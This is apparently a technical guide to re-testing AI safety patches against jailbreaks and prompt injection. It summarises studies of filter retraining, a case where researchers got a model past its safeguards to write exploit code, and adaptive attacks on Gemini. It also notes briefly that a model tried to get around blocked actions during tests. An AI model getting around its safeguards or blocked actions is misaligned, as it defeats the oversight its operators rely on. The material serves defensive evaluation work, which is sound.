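Ming, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*, patched a commercial filter made by the security company Sangfor in six rounds, retraining it in each round to deal with one new threat. They measured its performance with the F1 score, which has a maximum of 100 and falls when a filter misses harmful messages or flags harmless ones.

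| Threat, in the order patched | Original filter | Just before its own patch | After its own patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests rewritten in classical Chinese | 72.7 | 72.7 | 96.7 |
| Misinformation about territorial sovereignty | 21.6 | 24.6 | 99.0 |
| Misinformation that could cause physical harm | 61.0 | 70.0 | 99.2 |
| Help with gambling | 52.4 | 60.0 | 98.6 |
| Role-play | 84.1 | 87.3 | 98.4 |
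| Requests disguised as mathematics | 58.0 | 68.7 | 97.0 |

Most of the improvement on mathematical disguises came from the patch for that threat. Five earlier rounds of patches for other threats raised the score by about 11 points, and this patch then added 28. A team can't assume that a patch for one technique will protect against another.

The patches generalised better to other attacks that used the same technique. For each of the three disguises, the researchers built a separate test from published attacks that they hadn't used in training. Scores rose from 74.8 to 94.0 for classical Chinese, from 88.6 to 98.0 for role-play and from 77.3 to 92.4 for mathematical disguises. These results are more convincing than the scores in the final column of the table, which were bound to be high because Sangfor required a version to score at least 95 on the new threat before deploying it.

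The role-play patch, which retrained the filter, cut the share of harmless role-play messages it flagged from 67% to 1.7%. The share of harmful ones it caught only rose from 97.4% to 97.7%, so a suite containing only attacks would have shown almost no improvement.

Over two months, the automated process dealt with 14 of 15 new threats. The exception was an attack in a language with little available training text. After two failed attempts, Sangfor passed it to human specialists. The researchers attribute the failure to the weakness in that language of the models that wrote the training examples. A team that uses a language model to translate its variants may have the same problem, so somebody who speaks the language should check the translations.

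### The patch that returned Claude Fable 5 to service

*Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how a disputed safeguard failure led to the withdrawal of two of the most advanced models available. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and, for selected partners, Mythos 5, which is the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. On 12 June, after learning of their report, the US government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationalities in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

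To stop the behaviour described in the report, Anthropic trained a new *classifier*, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks dangerous requests or answers. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic said the new classifier blocked the specific technique in over 99% of cases, and that in the rest the model might provide information too general to help an attacker.

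The figure applies to one technique used against one set of safeguards, and Anthropic doesn't claim that it covers other ways of obtaining the same help. The announcement doesn't define "case", which could mean a repeated attempt at one of Amazon's own prompts, a new wording of one, or the same technique applied to different software. Repeated attempts would show only that Anthropic had fixed the exact inputs, while a varied set would be evidence that it had fixed the technique.

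The announcement doesn't give the number of trials either. Blocking 119 of 120 attempts and blocking 11,900 of 12,000 both come to 99.2%, but the 95% interval is about 95.4% to 99.9% for the first and 99.0% to 99.3% for the second. The announcement also omits the old classifier's block rate on the same cases, so readers can't tell how much the patch helped. The trade publication CyberScoop later reported the figure more precisely, as "99.9%", which would allow one failure in 1,000 attempts instead of almost one in 100.

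Anthropic had an outside body, CAISI, test both the old and the new safeguards. According to Anthropic, CAISI agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". CAISI's judgment has some value because it had no product to sell and could compare the two versions directly. But the praise covers both versions, including the one that Amazon's researchers had got around, so it doesn't show what the new classifier added. The announcement includes no figures from CAISI's tests.

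The patch also made the product less useful. Anthropic said the classifier would flag harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but did not say how much more often. Users had already complained that Fable 5 was too restrictive when it first came out, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban*. Readers can't easily judge whether the patch was a good trade without knowing how often the classifier misses harmful requests and how often it flags harmless ones.

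People also disagreed about whether there was a failure that needed fixing. Anthropic found that less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities and that every model it tested could produce the same demonstration. It called the behaviour a borderline case involving routine defensive work. The security researcher Katie Moussouris went further, writing in a passage quoted by The Record, "That is not a guardrail bypass." She argued that defenders find, fix and test flaws every day.

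In a later post on its cybersecurity safeguards, Anthropic said it aimed to stop Fable 5 from writing exploits automatically and from finding vulnerabilities that other widely available models couldn't find, but not to block all vulnerability searches. It also blocked many lower-risk requests as a safety margin. By that standard, much of what the Amazon researchers obtained was lower-risk material within that margin, and the demonstration code was more serious.

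Later in 2026, Anthropic changed the rule for the next version, Fable 5.1, which may be used to find software vulnerabilities but not to develop exploits for them, according to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*. Partly as a result, users of Anthropic's coding tool could expect about 60% fewer interventions per session from the cybersecurity safeguards. A test case written in June that required the model to refuse to look for vulnerabilities would now fail the model for permitted behaviour.

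## Deciding how much of the suite to re-run

The patch may have broken some of the 36 cases that version A passed, and re-testing the four failed cases won't show whether it did. The hypothetical team can find out directly by running all 36 on version B. Whether the team can safely run fewer depends mostly on the kind of patch.

### How ordinary software selects its tests

In ordinary software, engineers can often show that a change cannot affect a particular test. *A Safe, Efficient Regression Test Selection Technique* (Rothermel and Harrold, 1997) describes a way to choose which tests to re-run after a change. A tool records every step from one statement to the next as each test runs on the old version. It then follows the old and new programs side by side and, wherever they first differ, selects every test that took that path.

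Their example is a short procedure that averages the numbers in a file. Its three tests use an empty file, a file with a negative number (which should produce an error), and a file containing 1, 2 and 3. A programmer adds a statement to the error branch and mistakenly deletes one from the branch for valid numbers. The method selects the second and third tests and skips the first, because the empty file never reached either branch.

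If a test doesn't run the changed code, the program runs the same statements in the same order as before. Rothermel and Harrold used this to prove that their method selects every existing test that could reveal a fault, as long as nothing else that might affect the program changes.

Even with this guarantee, selection saves work only if choosing the tests takes less work than running the ones left out. Rothermel and Harrold note that when a procedure is simple and has few tests, running them all may be less work.

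### Why a language model has no such map

A model uses its weights to produce every answer and reads the system prompt with every request, so if the team retrains the model or edits the prompt, every case runs "changed code". Similarly, when a programmer inserts a new check at the very start of the averaging procedure, the method selects all three tests.

The proof's condition also fails, because a model's answers vary between attempts even when nobody has changed anything. A case's last result therefore doesn't determine its next one.

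The map is still somewhat useful for the parts of the system that are ordinary code. If the team changes how the order-lookup tool fetches an order, it can check the logs for cases that called the tool and run those first. But a case that didn't call the tool on one attempt may call it on the next. If the team also rewrites the tool's description, which the model reads along with its instructions, the change can affect any case.

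Some developers without a map ask a language model which tests relate to a change. *Agentic Software Issue Resolution with Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of coding agents, calls this practice "unsound in both directions". The model may leave out a test that would have caught a regression, or include an irrelevant one that leads developers to reject a good patch.

In *CASPER*, Muse, Briand and colleagues (2026) describe a more careful substitute. They sorted 500 programming tasks into groups in which an agent behaved similarly, then ran the new version on a few tasks from each group. They used the results and the agent's logs to rank the groups by how likely the agent was to have got worse on them. Testing the groups in that order revealed declines sooner than testing them in random order. But the method needs detailed logs, results from past changes and at least one run per group,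 and a team with 40 cases could run the whole suite with less work.

### What a blocking filter can change

Suppose the patch adds a filter that can only block answers, and does not change the model or the system prompt. In a one-turn case that requires a refusal, the user now gets either the answer version A would have given or a block. If version A's answer was safe, both outcomes are safe, so the filter cannot turn that pass into a failure. The case might still fail on a re-run, but only because the model's answers vary.

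This reasoning holds only if the new filter is added without replacing an old one. It also requires that the system not prompt the model again after blocking an answer, because the second answer could be worse.

The filter can still do harm by blocking legitimate requests, as Anthropic's new classifier for Fable 5 did more often during routine coding. So the team should run all its harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, even if it carries forward the passes from one-turn tests.

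In multi-step tasks, a block can also change what an agent does next. An assistant that can't open an order to get the address might search old emails and find another customer's address. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes tried to get around a blocked action. A block may also leave a job half finished, for instance when the assistant has cancelled an order but not yet placed the replacement. The team needs to rerun these cases from the start.

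For one-turn cases, the team can often test an output filter without calling the model. It passes the stored answers from version A through the new filter and counts an answer as safe if it was already safe or the filter blocks it. Because the model and prompt haven't changed, the old answers are still a fair sample of what the model would produce. If the team made 15 attempts at each case, it can re-score all of them. The team can test an input filter the same way, using the stored requests.

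Re-scoring matters even more when the team loosens, retrains or replaces a filter, since the new version may let through answers that the old one blocked. Re-scoring requires the model's original answers, so if the team stored only the block messages, it has to run the model again. Re-scoring also works for scripted conversations with fixed earlier replies, but not for conversations in which a block would have changed the later turns.

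### Edits to the system prompt

Editing only the white space in a prompt can change a model's answers. In *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?*, Rong He (2026) tested two small models on 240 questions, using ten versions of a set of instructions that differed only in white space. The changes in Qwen3-4B's results ranged from −0.4 to +1.7 percentage points, and those in Phi-4-mini's from −1.7 to +4.2. The largest change equals ten questions. In an earlier test on another set of 180 questions, repeating identical prompts changed the verdict on only 2.

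Edits meant to fix a failure did more harm than good in Rong He's first experiment, in which Qwen3-4B was given one of its own wrong answers and rewrote its instructions. On average, the new instructions fixed 28% of the old failures but broke 31% of the answers that had been right, and the score fell by 19 points. More than half of the newly wrong answers failed on form, for instance by running past the length limit. The model had often rewritten the line that controlled length and format.

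In a second experiment, the model couldn't edit that line, and its revisions broke only 5% to 7% of the right answers. At that rate, an edit would break about two of the invented team's 36 passes. Confining an edit to one section of the instructions reduced the breakage by 0.6 points for Qwen3-4B and increased it by 2.4 points for Phi-4-mini, so a team can't assume that a new sentence about refunds will affect only the refund cases.

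Muse and colleagues found a similar effect from a change that real developers had made to a coding agent. The developers reworded the instructions for submitting finished work and renamed the submission command. With the same model, the agent solved 50.6% of the 500 tasks, down from 56.4%, and results got worse in 28 of 52 groups of tasks. Another prompt change raised the share solved from 37.8% to 62.4%, but results still got worse in 12 of 60 groups. A single extra failure was enough to count a group as worse, so chance probably explains some of these declines.

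These experiments measured ability, but *Enmo Safety* (2026) covers safety. It describes an automated process that proposed new clauses for Claude Haiku 4.5's system prompt and tested each on a fixed set before deciding whether to accept it. Two of the rejected clauses would have raised the share of unsafe answers from about 1% or less to 2.2% and 3.3%. In a set of about 90 cases, that is two and three failures, too few to show that the clauses caused the increase.

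The process also rejected a good clause after a platform error left one result missing. It compared 1 failure in 89 cases with 1 in 90 and treated the difference as a rise in the failure rate. A team that compares a partial re-test with an older full run can make the same mistake, so it should compare results case by case.

The size of a patch doesn't indicate how many cases it can change. The learned prefix that Arif and colleagues used as a safety patch adds only 0.003% to Llama-2-7B's parameter count and leaves the model's weights unchanged. But the prefix comes before every input, so it can change the result of any case.

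### Cases that flip after a model update

Researchers call an item a *negative flip* if the old model got it right and the new one gets it wrong. In a red-team suite, this is a regression. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) gave an early definition for image classifiers. *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!* (2021) applied the measure to language models and compared the problem to regressions in software testing. For a release decision, the useful figure is the share of previously right answers that become wrong, because the invented team wants to know how many of its 36 passes might now fail.

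Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, measured that share for five updates within families of open models. The table shows the lowest and highest figures.

| Test | Change in accuracy, percentage points | Right answers that became wrong |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | −0.6 to +14.2 | 24.7% to 29.3% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | +1.1 to +7.6 | 29.4% to 47.2% |
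| GSM8K (school mathematics) | +3.1 to +35.6 | 2.6% to 23.6% |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | +1.8 to +32.0 | 5.2% to 55.2% |
| HumanEval (programming) | +1.2 to +18.3 | 10.4% to 25.4% |
| MBPP (programming) | +2.2 to +15.0 | 10.1% to 14.0% |

Accuracy rose in 29 of the 30 comparisons, but in a typical comparison the new model got about a fifth of the old model's correct answers wrong. At that rate, about seven of the 36 passes would become failures. At the lowest rate in the table, about one would.

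The two multiple-choice tests probably exaggerate the problem. The models had to answer without reasoning, and scored so low that many of their right answers must have been guesses. Sheng and Lu also tested each question only once per model, so some flips may be ordinary variation between attempts.

Asking each question repeatedly shows that many changes between model versions are real. In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) asked four models the same 2,000 MMLU-Pro questions ten times each. From Llama 3 to Llama 3.1, accuracy rose by 1.6 points, while 11.0% of the questions reliably improved and 10.3% reliably got worse. From Qwen 2.5 to Qwen 3, 15.3% improved and 12.7% got worse, although shuffling the version labels could produce as many declines by chance. For the Llama pair, asking each question once at temperature zero missed 42% of the reliable changes.

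A small rise in the total score is therefore weak evidence that an update caused few new failures. *MUSCLE* (2024) reports more negative flips in updates with smaller average gains, with negative flip rates above 60% in some comparisons.

There is less evidence about refusals. According to *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026), average behaviour stays fairly stable within a model family. On one test of hateful language, the rate of unnecessary refusals rose only from 6.6% for Llama-2-7B to 8.6% for Llama-3.1-8B, and harmful compliance stayed below 0.12%. But *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) found that newer GPT and Claude models refused substantially less often than their predecessors, while a newer Qwen model refused more often. Neither result shows how many individual cases changed, and an average can stay stable while many cases change in opposite directions. Resistance to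 attack can also decline separately from accuracy, a distinction that *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) makes for other kinds of machine learning.

All these updates replaced one model with another, so a light round of retraining may break fewer cases, but the team can't tell in advance which cases will break. In Cacioli's tests, the questions that changed for Llama were almost unrelated to those that changed for Qwen, and Llama got worse at physics while Qwen got worse at law.

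Sheng and Lu found no signal that identified the flips across all tasks and updates. Most of the signals they tried require running the new model on the question, which is the work the team hopes to avoid. The old model's confidence is available beforehand. On MMLU-Pro, 74% to 84% of the time, it was lower for a question that flipped than for one that stayed right. On HumanEval, the figure was only 44% to 64%, where chance would give 50%.

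### The side effects of targeted repairs

In *PatchBench*, Canesse and colleagues tested whether a patch aimed at individual failures disturbs a model's behaviour on requests close to those failures. They began with 27,870 prompts from 37 public jailbreak datasets and removed duplicates and unsuitable items, leaving 15,314. Eight open models each answered every prompt, and an automatic classifier picked out 6,380 of the 122,512 answers that appeared to give harmful help. Another model ranked these by harmfulness, comparing them in pairs. People then reviewed the top 200 for each model and kept 50, which gave 400 confirmed failures.

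Only 68 of the 309 distinct prompts in the final set appeared in the top 50 failures for more than one model. The true overlap is probably larger, because a prompt could cause a second model to fail without reaching that model's top 50. Even so, a suite built from one model's failures may miss many of the next model's.

The repairs add a "refusal" signal inside the model as it processes a request. AST adds the signal for every request, while CAST adds it only when the request resembles known harmful ones. AdaSteer and AlphaSteer vary its strength from request to request. The table shows the averages for the four small models in the main experiment.

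| Repair | Refused the original prompt and harmful variants | Answered similar harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.4% | 98.4% |
| CAST | 72.5% | 80.3% |
| AlphaSteer | 79.8% | 89.7% |
| AdaSteer | 85.3% | 83.1% |
| AST | 90.2% | 51.5% |

The selective methods did less damage than AST, but all had side effects. AlphaSteer made Llama 3.1 8B refuse harmless requests that had the same structure as harmful ones, while CAST on Gemma 4B mostly affected harmless requests that shared alarming words with harmful ones. A re-run should therefore include both kinds of harmless request. A patch's side effects on one model are also a poor guide to its side effects on another. AST did more damage than AlphaSteer on the small models, but on the much larger Llama 4 Scout, AST preserved 94.5% of harmless answers and AlphaSteer only 74.8%.

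The automatic judge agreed with human reviewers on 92.6% of a sample of 202 answers, and harmless and harmful variants written by a different model gave similar averages. But Canesse and colleagues didn't test whether a repair made the model more vulnerable to unrelated attacks it used to resist. The results therefore support adding harmless requests to a re-run, but they don't justify leaving out the 36 tests the model previously passed.

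### How many cases a random sample needs

If the team can't predict which cases will break, it might re-run a random sample. Suppose the patch broke 3 of the 36 passing cases, and those three now always fail. That is 8% of the passes, well within the range of the update studies. If the team runs 12 cases at random, it will miss the problem only if all three broken cases are among the 24 it leaves out:

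24/36 × 23/35 × 22/34 = 28%

The sample therefore finds at least one broken case 72% of the time. With b broken cases and a sample of s, the general formula for the chance of finding at least one is

1 − C(36 − b, s) / C(36, s)

where C(n, s) is the number of ways to choose s cases from n.

| Broken cases among the 36 | Chance that a random 12 finds at least one | Cases needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
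| 1 | 33% | 35 |
| 2 | 56% | 28 |
| 3 | 72% | 23 |
| 5 | 89% | 16 |
| 7 | 96% | 12 |

If a patch has broken three of the suite's 36 cases, the team must re-run 23 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one of them. If it has broken only one, the team must re-run 35. A small sample is likely to reveal a problem only when the patch has broken many cases.

Sampling avoids many more re-runs in a large suite. If 300 of 3,600 passing cases were broken, the same proportion as 3 of 36, re-running a random 35 would find at least one broken case 95% of the time. The required sample size depends mainly on the share of broken cases, so it is a large fraction of a small suite.

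The table's figures also depend on broken cases always failing. If three broken cases each fail half the time, one attempt at all 36 cases will reveal at least one of them 87.5% of the time, but one attempt at a random 12 will do so only 43% of the time. Even a full run then needs repeated attempts.

The team can still save time by running the severe cases first, then those closest to the patched failures. If any of these shows a confirmed regression, the team can stop and fix the patch. Otherwise, it runs the rest of the suite, so a good patch still gets a full result.

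### Choosing the re-run for each patch

*Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends keeping a frozen regression suite of the most valuable cases and running all of it whenever the model, the prompt templates or the ranking of retrieved documents changes, or after a major update to the documents. This is a reasonable default for a suite of 40, because testing the four failures ten times on both versions takes 80 attempts, and running the other 36 cases once each would add only 36 more.

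A team that cannot run the full suite should look for a patch that needs less testing, such as an added filter instead of a new prompt. If it decides to release without a full run, it should run every severe case, list the cases it didn't run and get a written exception from a named person. In the table, every re-run includes the failed cases and the harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

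| Patch | Least acceptable re-run | When a full run is required | If cost or time forbids it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added filter that only blocks | All multi-step cases; stored answers re-scored for one-turn cases | The system asks the model for a new answer after a block | Use the filter only in one-turn chats until the team has run the multi-step cases |
| Loosened, retrained or replaced filter | All multi-step cases; every stored answer re-scored as the model wrote it | The team didn't store the unfiltered answers, or has changed the model or prompt since | Keep the old filter running beside the new one, and test the pair as an added filter |
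| Change to a tool's code | Ordinary software tests; every case that has called the tool or could call it | The change alters the tool's description or the kind of information it returns | Switch the tool off, if the system can run safely without it, or restore the old code |
| Edited system prompt or learned prefix | Every case | Always | Restore the old prompt and block the known failures with an added filter |
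| Retrained or replaced model, or a change to its internal signals | Every case, with repeated attempts at severe ones | Always | Keep the old model in service with an added filter, or delay the release |

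## What happens when the same suite is used again and again

If the hypothetical team re-runs all 40 cases after every patch, it gets a complete result each time, but the developers also learn which cases still fail and aim the next patch at those. After a dozen rounds, the score may have risen a lot even though the system is barely better at resisting other attacks. Machine learning researchers call this *overfitting* to the test set.

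### How a suite wears out

Developers can overfit without meaning to, just by fixing the failures they can see. A narrow fix can also make the system more vulnerable to other attacks. *AutoPI* (2026) cites an experiment on prompt injection in which researchers trained a model on extra attacks that mostly followed two templates. A different family of attacks then succeeded 30.7% of the time, up from 25.7%.

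Cases also leak into training data. A team may publish its suite, or copy failed cases into a bug tracker that later supplies training examples. *GuardNet* (2026) describes a detector of malicious prompts that got a perfect F1 score on a test set that overlapped with public data. On 200 unseen examples, its F1 score was zero, so it caught none of the attacks. The two sets may have contained different kinds of attack, so leakage may not explain the whole drop.

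*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) compared safety filters on 1,300 prompts from public benchmarks and 145 new, private ones. Qwen3Guard-8B, the filter with the highest overall accuracy, was 57.2 percentage points less accurate on the new prompts, while Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B was only 6.5 points less accurate. The new prompts were harder because they hid the harm in the context instead of stating it openly, but difficulty alone doesn't easily explain why one filter's accuracy fell so much more than the other's.

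Leakage of test material into training makes a model look safer in a test of refusals and more dangerous in a test of ability. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can exploit 41 known flaws in a browser's JavaScript engine. OpenAI suspects the model had seen some of the material in training. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the intended flaw, then recalled a different published flaw and used that instead.

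Even without overfitting or leakage, scores eventually reach the maximum. A system that fails on 2% of similar attacks will pass all 40 cases 45% of the time, and one that fails on 0.1% will pass them all 96% of the time. Once every new version scores 39 or 40, the suite can still catch an old failure that returns, but it can hardly show whether one version is safer than another.

### The best of ten patches

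Choosing among patches by their scores inflates the winning score, even if nobody has fitted a patch to the cases. Suppose the developers prepare ten candidate patches, and the system would have a true pass rate of 90% with any of them. The chance that a particular candidate scores 39 or 40 is

0.9<sup>40</sup> + 40 × 0.1 × 0.9<sup>39</sup> = 8.0%

If the ten results are independent, the chance that at least one candidate does so is

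1 − (1 − 0.080)<sup>10</sup> = 57%

The best of the ten will score 38.6 on average, although each has an expected score of 36. There is a 92% chance that at least one will reach the team's threshold of 38.

Running the full suite again on the winning patch may show that its score was lucky. If failures vary at random from one attempt to the next, the winner's second score will average 36. If each patch instead reliably stops a different set of attacks, the winner will keep scoring 39 on this suite, and only new cases will show that it is no better than the others. A team that reports the best score should also report how many candidates it tried.

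### The theory of reusing a test set

Reuse does little damage when the developers choose all their versions before seeing any results. With k versions and n independent cases, the chance that any measured pass rate is more than ε from the true one is at most

2k × e<sup>−2ε²n</sup>

Testing ten times as many versions requires only a modest increase in n, because the exponential term shrinks quickly as n grows. The formula no longer holds once developers use earlier scores to design the next version.

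Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, showed how a contestant in a machine learning competition could climb the public leaderboard without learning anything about the task, by submitting answers repeatedly and watching the scores. For a test with yes-or-no answers, the contestant submits many sets of random guesses, keeps those that score above 50%, and combines them by majority vote. In a simulation with 12,000 answers, of which the leaderboard used 4,000, the combined guesses scored well above chance on the leaderboard but got only about half of the other 8,000 right. A team that keeps every change that happens to raise its score is doing something similar, though less efficiently.

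The error from this attack grows in proportion to √(k/n). Blum and Hardt's remedy, the *Ladder*, shows a new score only if that score beats the previous best by a set margin. Otherwise, it repeats the previous best, so contestants can't learn from small changes. The Ladder's worst-case error grows only as (log(k)/n)<sup>1/3</sup>, apart from a constant and a small extra logarithmic term. Blum and Hardt also proved that no method can guarantee an error that grows more slowly than √(log(k)/n).

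In one version of the Ladder, the margin is the standard deviation of the case-by-case differences divided by √n. In the invented team's full run of version B, three cases improved, two got worse and 35 stayed the same. The standard deviation is 0.357, so the margin is 0.357/√40, or 5.6 percentage points. Version B's lead of one case is 2.5 points, which is below the margin, so the Ladder would still show 36 of 40.

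The Ladder's guarantee is no use for a suite this small. With 40 cases and ten versions, Blum and Hardt's bound allows an error of about 90 percentage points at 95% confidence, even with the best choice of margin. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) reports that the number of cases needed grows roughly as 1/ε³, where ε is the permitted error, so halving the error takes about eight times as many cases.

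These are worst-case results, and ordinary reuse can be much less harmful. Blum and Hardt re-scored 1,785 real submissions to a competition on predicting photo quality and found little overfitting on the original leaderboard. They suggest that people who use a test set only to check whether a new version clearly beats the last one are in effect following the Ladder's rule. But those contestants couldn't see the correct answers, while the invented team's developers can read every case and its pass condition.

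### How many release decisions a test set can support

Renggli, Karlaš and colleagues (2019), in *Continuous Integration of Machine Learning Models with ease.ml/ci*, turned this kind of theory into a planning tool. A team specifies the number of release decisions H, the permitted error ε and the acceptable chance δ of exceeding that error in any decision. If the developers don't see the results, the number of cases needed to measure a pass rate is

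n = (ln H + ln(1/δ)) / 2ε²

If they learn after each decision whether the version passed, it is

n = (H × ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2ε²

The second formula gives a larger number because the developers get one of two answers from each decision. After H decisions there are 2<sup>H</sup> possible histories, each of which could lead them to build a different version, and the test set has to be reliable for all of these versions. In one example, Renggli and colleagues allow an error of 5 percentage points, with a 0.01% chance of exceeding it, over 32 decisions whose results the developers see. This takes 6,279 cases. Allowing an error of only 1 point takes about 157,000.

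The next table uses a more relaxed 5% chance of exceeding the permitted error.

| Release decisions | Cases needed for an error of 5 points: results hidden | Cases needed: results shown | Error with 40 cases: results hidden | Error with 40 cases: results shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,060 | 1,986 | 26 points | 35 points |
| 32 | 1,293 | 5,036 | 28 points | 56 points |
| 100 | 1,521 | 14,463 | 31 points | 95 points |

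This method requires 600 cases for even a single decision, so 40 cases are too few even before the suite is reused. The formulas are cautious because they cover every possible pass rate. Renggli and colleagues also found that far fewer cases are needed when a new version changes few answers. If it changes at most 10% of them, the number needed to measure differences to within one point over 32 decisions, with results shown, falls from about 642,000 to 67,000.

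Renggli and colleagues thought it reasonable for many users to label 30,000 to 60,000 cases for every 32 decisions, since an engineer might label an ordinary example in two seconds. A red-team case takes far longer to write and check. The formulas also assume that the cases are a random sample from a stable population, the verdicts are correct, and developers learn only whether a version passed. A suite of past failures isn't a random sample, attackers change their methods, and developers usually read the failed conversations. So the numbers in the table are not a guarantee for a red-team suite, even one with thousands of cases.

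### What a clean regression run leaves out

Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI tested the model and its safeguards against jailbreaks from earlier testing periods and found no material regressions. Systematic variations on known attacks produced no successful exploits on ExploitBench. But automated searches for new techniques found additional jailbreaks that got Astra to help develop exploits. OpenAI added protections against them and continued testing.

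The regression run was still useful, since it showed that old attacks hadn't started working again. It couldn't show how many other attacks would work, because OpenAI already had the chance to defend against every attack in the run. OpenAI doesn't say how many old jailbreaks it tested or how large a change would have counted as "material".

The searches that found the new jailbreaks had advantages that an ordinary attacker lacks. Many of the testers could read the model's reasoning and OpenAI's internal safeguard policies, and one part of the work used an estimated 200,000 GPU-hours for the tested model alone. Four private red-teaming companies, with less access, found no jailbreaks that met OpenAI's severity criteria. The new jailbreaks may therefore have been hard for outsiders to find, but a team that ran only the old attacks would have missed them.

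### Fixed attacks and adaptive attackers

An *adaptive* attacker studies the defence and changes the attack until it works. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) shows how much this can change a test result. The team at Google DeepMind trained Gemini 2.5 to resist prompt injection, then tested it on 1,799 prompts containing attacks developed against Gemini 2.0. They also searched for new attacks against Gemini 2.5 itself. The table compares the attack success rates, using the strongest of three search methods for the adaptive tests.

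| Test | Gemini 2.0 | Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,799 fixed prompts | 92% | 18% |
| Adaptive attack through an email | 99.8% | 53.6% |
| Adaptive attack through a calendar entry | 100% | 94.6% |

Shi and colleagues say that the fixed prompts alone would have led them to overestimate Gemini 2.5's robustness. The rows aren't exactly comparable, since the fixed set covers more situations and the adaptive figures are for the best attack found. The researchers also tested the model without the other safeguards in Google's products. The training helped by reducing the success rate of one of the weaker search methods from 98.6% to zero in the calendar test, but an attacker can choose the method that still works.

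*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences, most with originally reported attack success rates near zero. Adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. For two of the defences, attacks from a fixed benchmark had succeeded as little as 1% of the time, but an adaptive search raised the rate above 95% for both. The researchers checked the successful attacks by hand to make sure they didn't exploit mistakes in the scoring.

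Some protections hold up better than others. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine defence configurations against an automated attacker that tried to extract secrets. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. Ordinary program code that checked each answer before the user saw it let through no secrets in 15,000 attacks. Such a check works better for a password or an email address than for dangerous advice, which can take too many forms to list.

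Adaptive tests don't make fixed ones unnecessary. Shi and colleagues tested eight defences against three search methods on Gemini 2.0, and fixed attacks did better than adaptive ones in eight of the 24 pairings. A defence can make an automated search harder to steer without removing the weakness. *AutoDojo* (2026) also found some adaptive scores below the fixed ones, mostly for weak defences that failed against both. Even a broad adaptive search can miss weaknesses. *AutoPI* cites a test in which Gemini 3.8 Flash withstood a general adaptive attacker in 60% of scenarios, but in only 36% when the attacker had to concentrate on a single technique.

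Adaptive tests also take much more work. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) used 420 cases for its fixed attacks but only 40 for its adaptive ones, because running every adaptive attack on every case would have been too expensive. A practical plan for the invented team is to run its fixed suite after every patch and an adaptive search before each major release. Each search should start afresh so that it tests the new defence, not the last one.

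### Measuring the cost of an attack

Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers large computing budgets because they wanted to know whether each defence could fail, not how much work that would take. The amount of work also matters for a release decision. A safeguard that stops most people for a week is better than one that stops them for a minute, even if a determined expert can eventually defeat both.

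In July 2026, the research nonprofit FAR.AI launched a public ranking of AI models based on the cost of finding a universal jailbreak. An attack counts as universal if it succeeds on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a subject area. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that finding one cost under $300 for Grok 4.5 and under $300 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and $24 in Grok's weakest area. The researchers found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one would cost more than $14,000.

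The cost of an attack has no fixed ceiling, so it can still distinguish between systems that all pass 100% of a fixed suite. When the search finds no successful attack, it gives only a lower limit on that cost, much as 40 passes in a row give only an upper limit on the failure rate. The figures also depend on FAR.AI's tools and its list of publicly known techniques. Better tools will make attacks cheaper even if the model doesn't change, and developers can train against the techniques on the list. FAR.AI excluded the more complex adaptive attacks from this first version, so a determined attacker might succeed for less.

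### Keeping a suite useful

A team can keep a reused suite informative for longer by hiding some cases from the developers, as OpenAI did with the attacker behind half of its fixed jailbreak set. Renggli and colleagues add a counter that records each use of the hidden set. Once the set has been used for its planned number of decisions, the developers can have it for debugging, and someone else supplies a new one. In a stricter version, the team also replaces the set as soon as a version passes. Until then, the developers learn only that each version failed, so the test needs no more cases than one whose results are hidden from them.

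The hypothetical team could ask a colleague to write ten new cases before each major release and keep them from the developers. Suppose a version passes 39 of the 40 familiar cases but only 6 of the new ones. Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of 0.4%, which is strong evidence that the new cases are harder for this version. The team should also run them on version A to find out whether they are harder for every version. If version A does just as badly, the new cases may simply be more difficult. If it does much better, the later patches have probably made the system worse at handling new attacks. Ten cases are enough to detect a gap this large, but not a small one.

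The date recorded for each new case lets the team check whether the model might have seen it in training. After Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench, OpenAI relied on a companion test made only of flaws disclosed between June and August 2026, after the model's training data ended. Astra still did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, so leakage couldn't explain its whole advantage. Developers have to renew a test like this for each new model, because its cases will be old by the time they train the next one.

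Cases that every version passes should not count toward the headline score. OpenAI retired two prompt injection tests, "Connectors" and "Search and Function-Calling", because recent models had saturated them. For GPT-5.2, OpenAI kept an older jailbreak test but removed the examples that all its models, including the much older GPT-4o, consistently handled safely.

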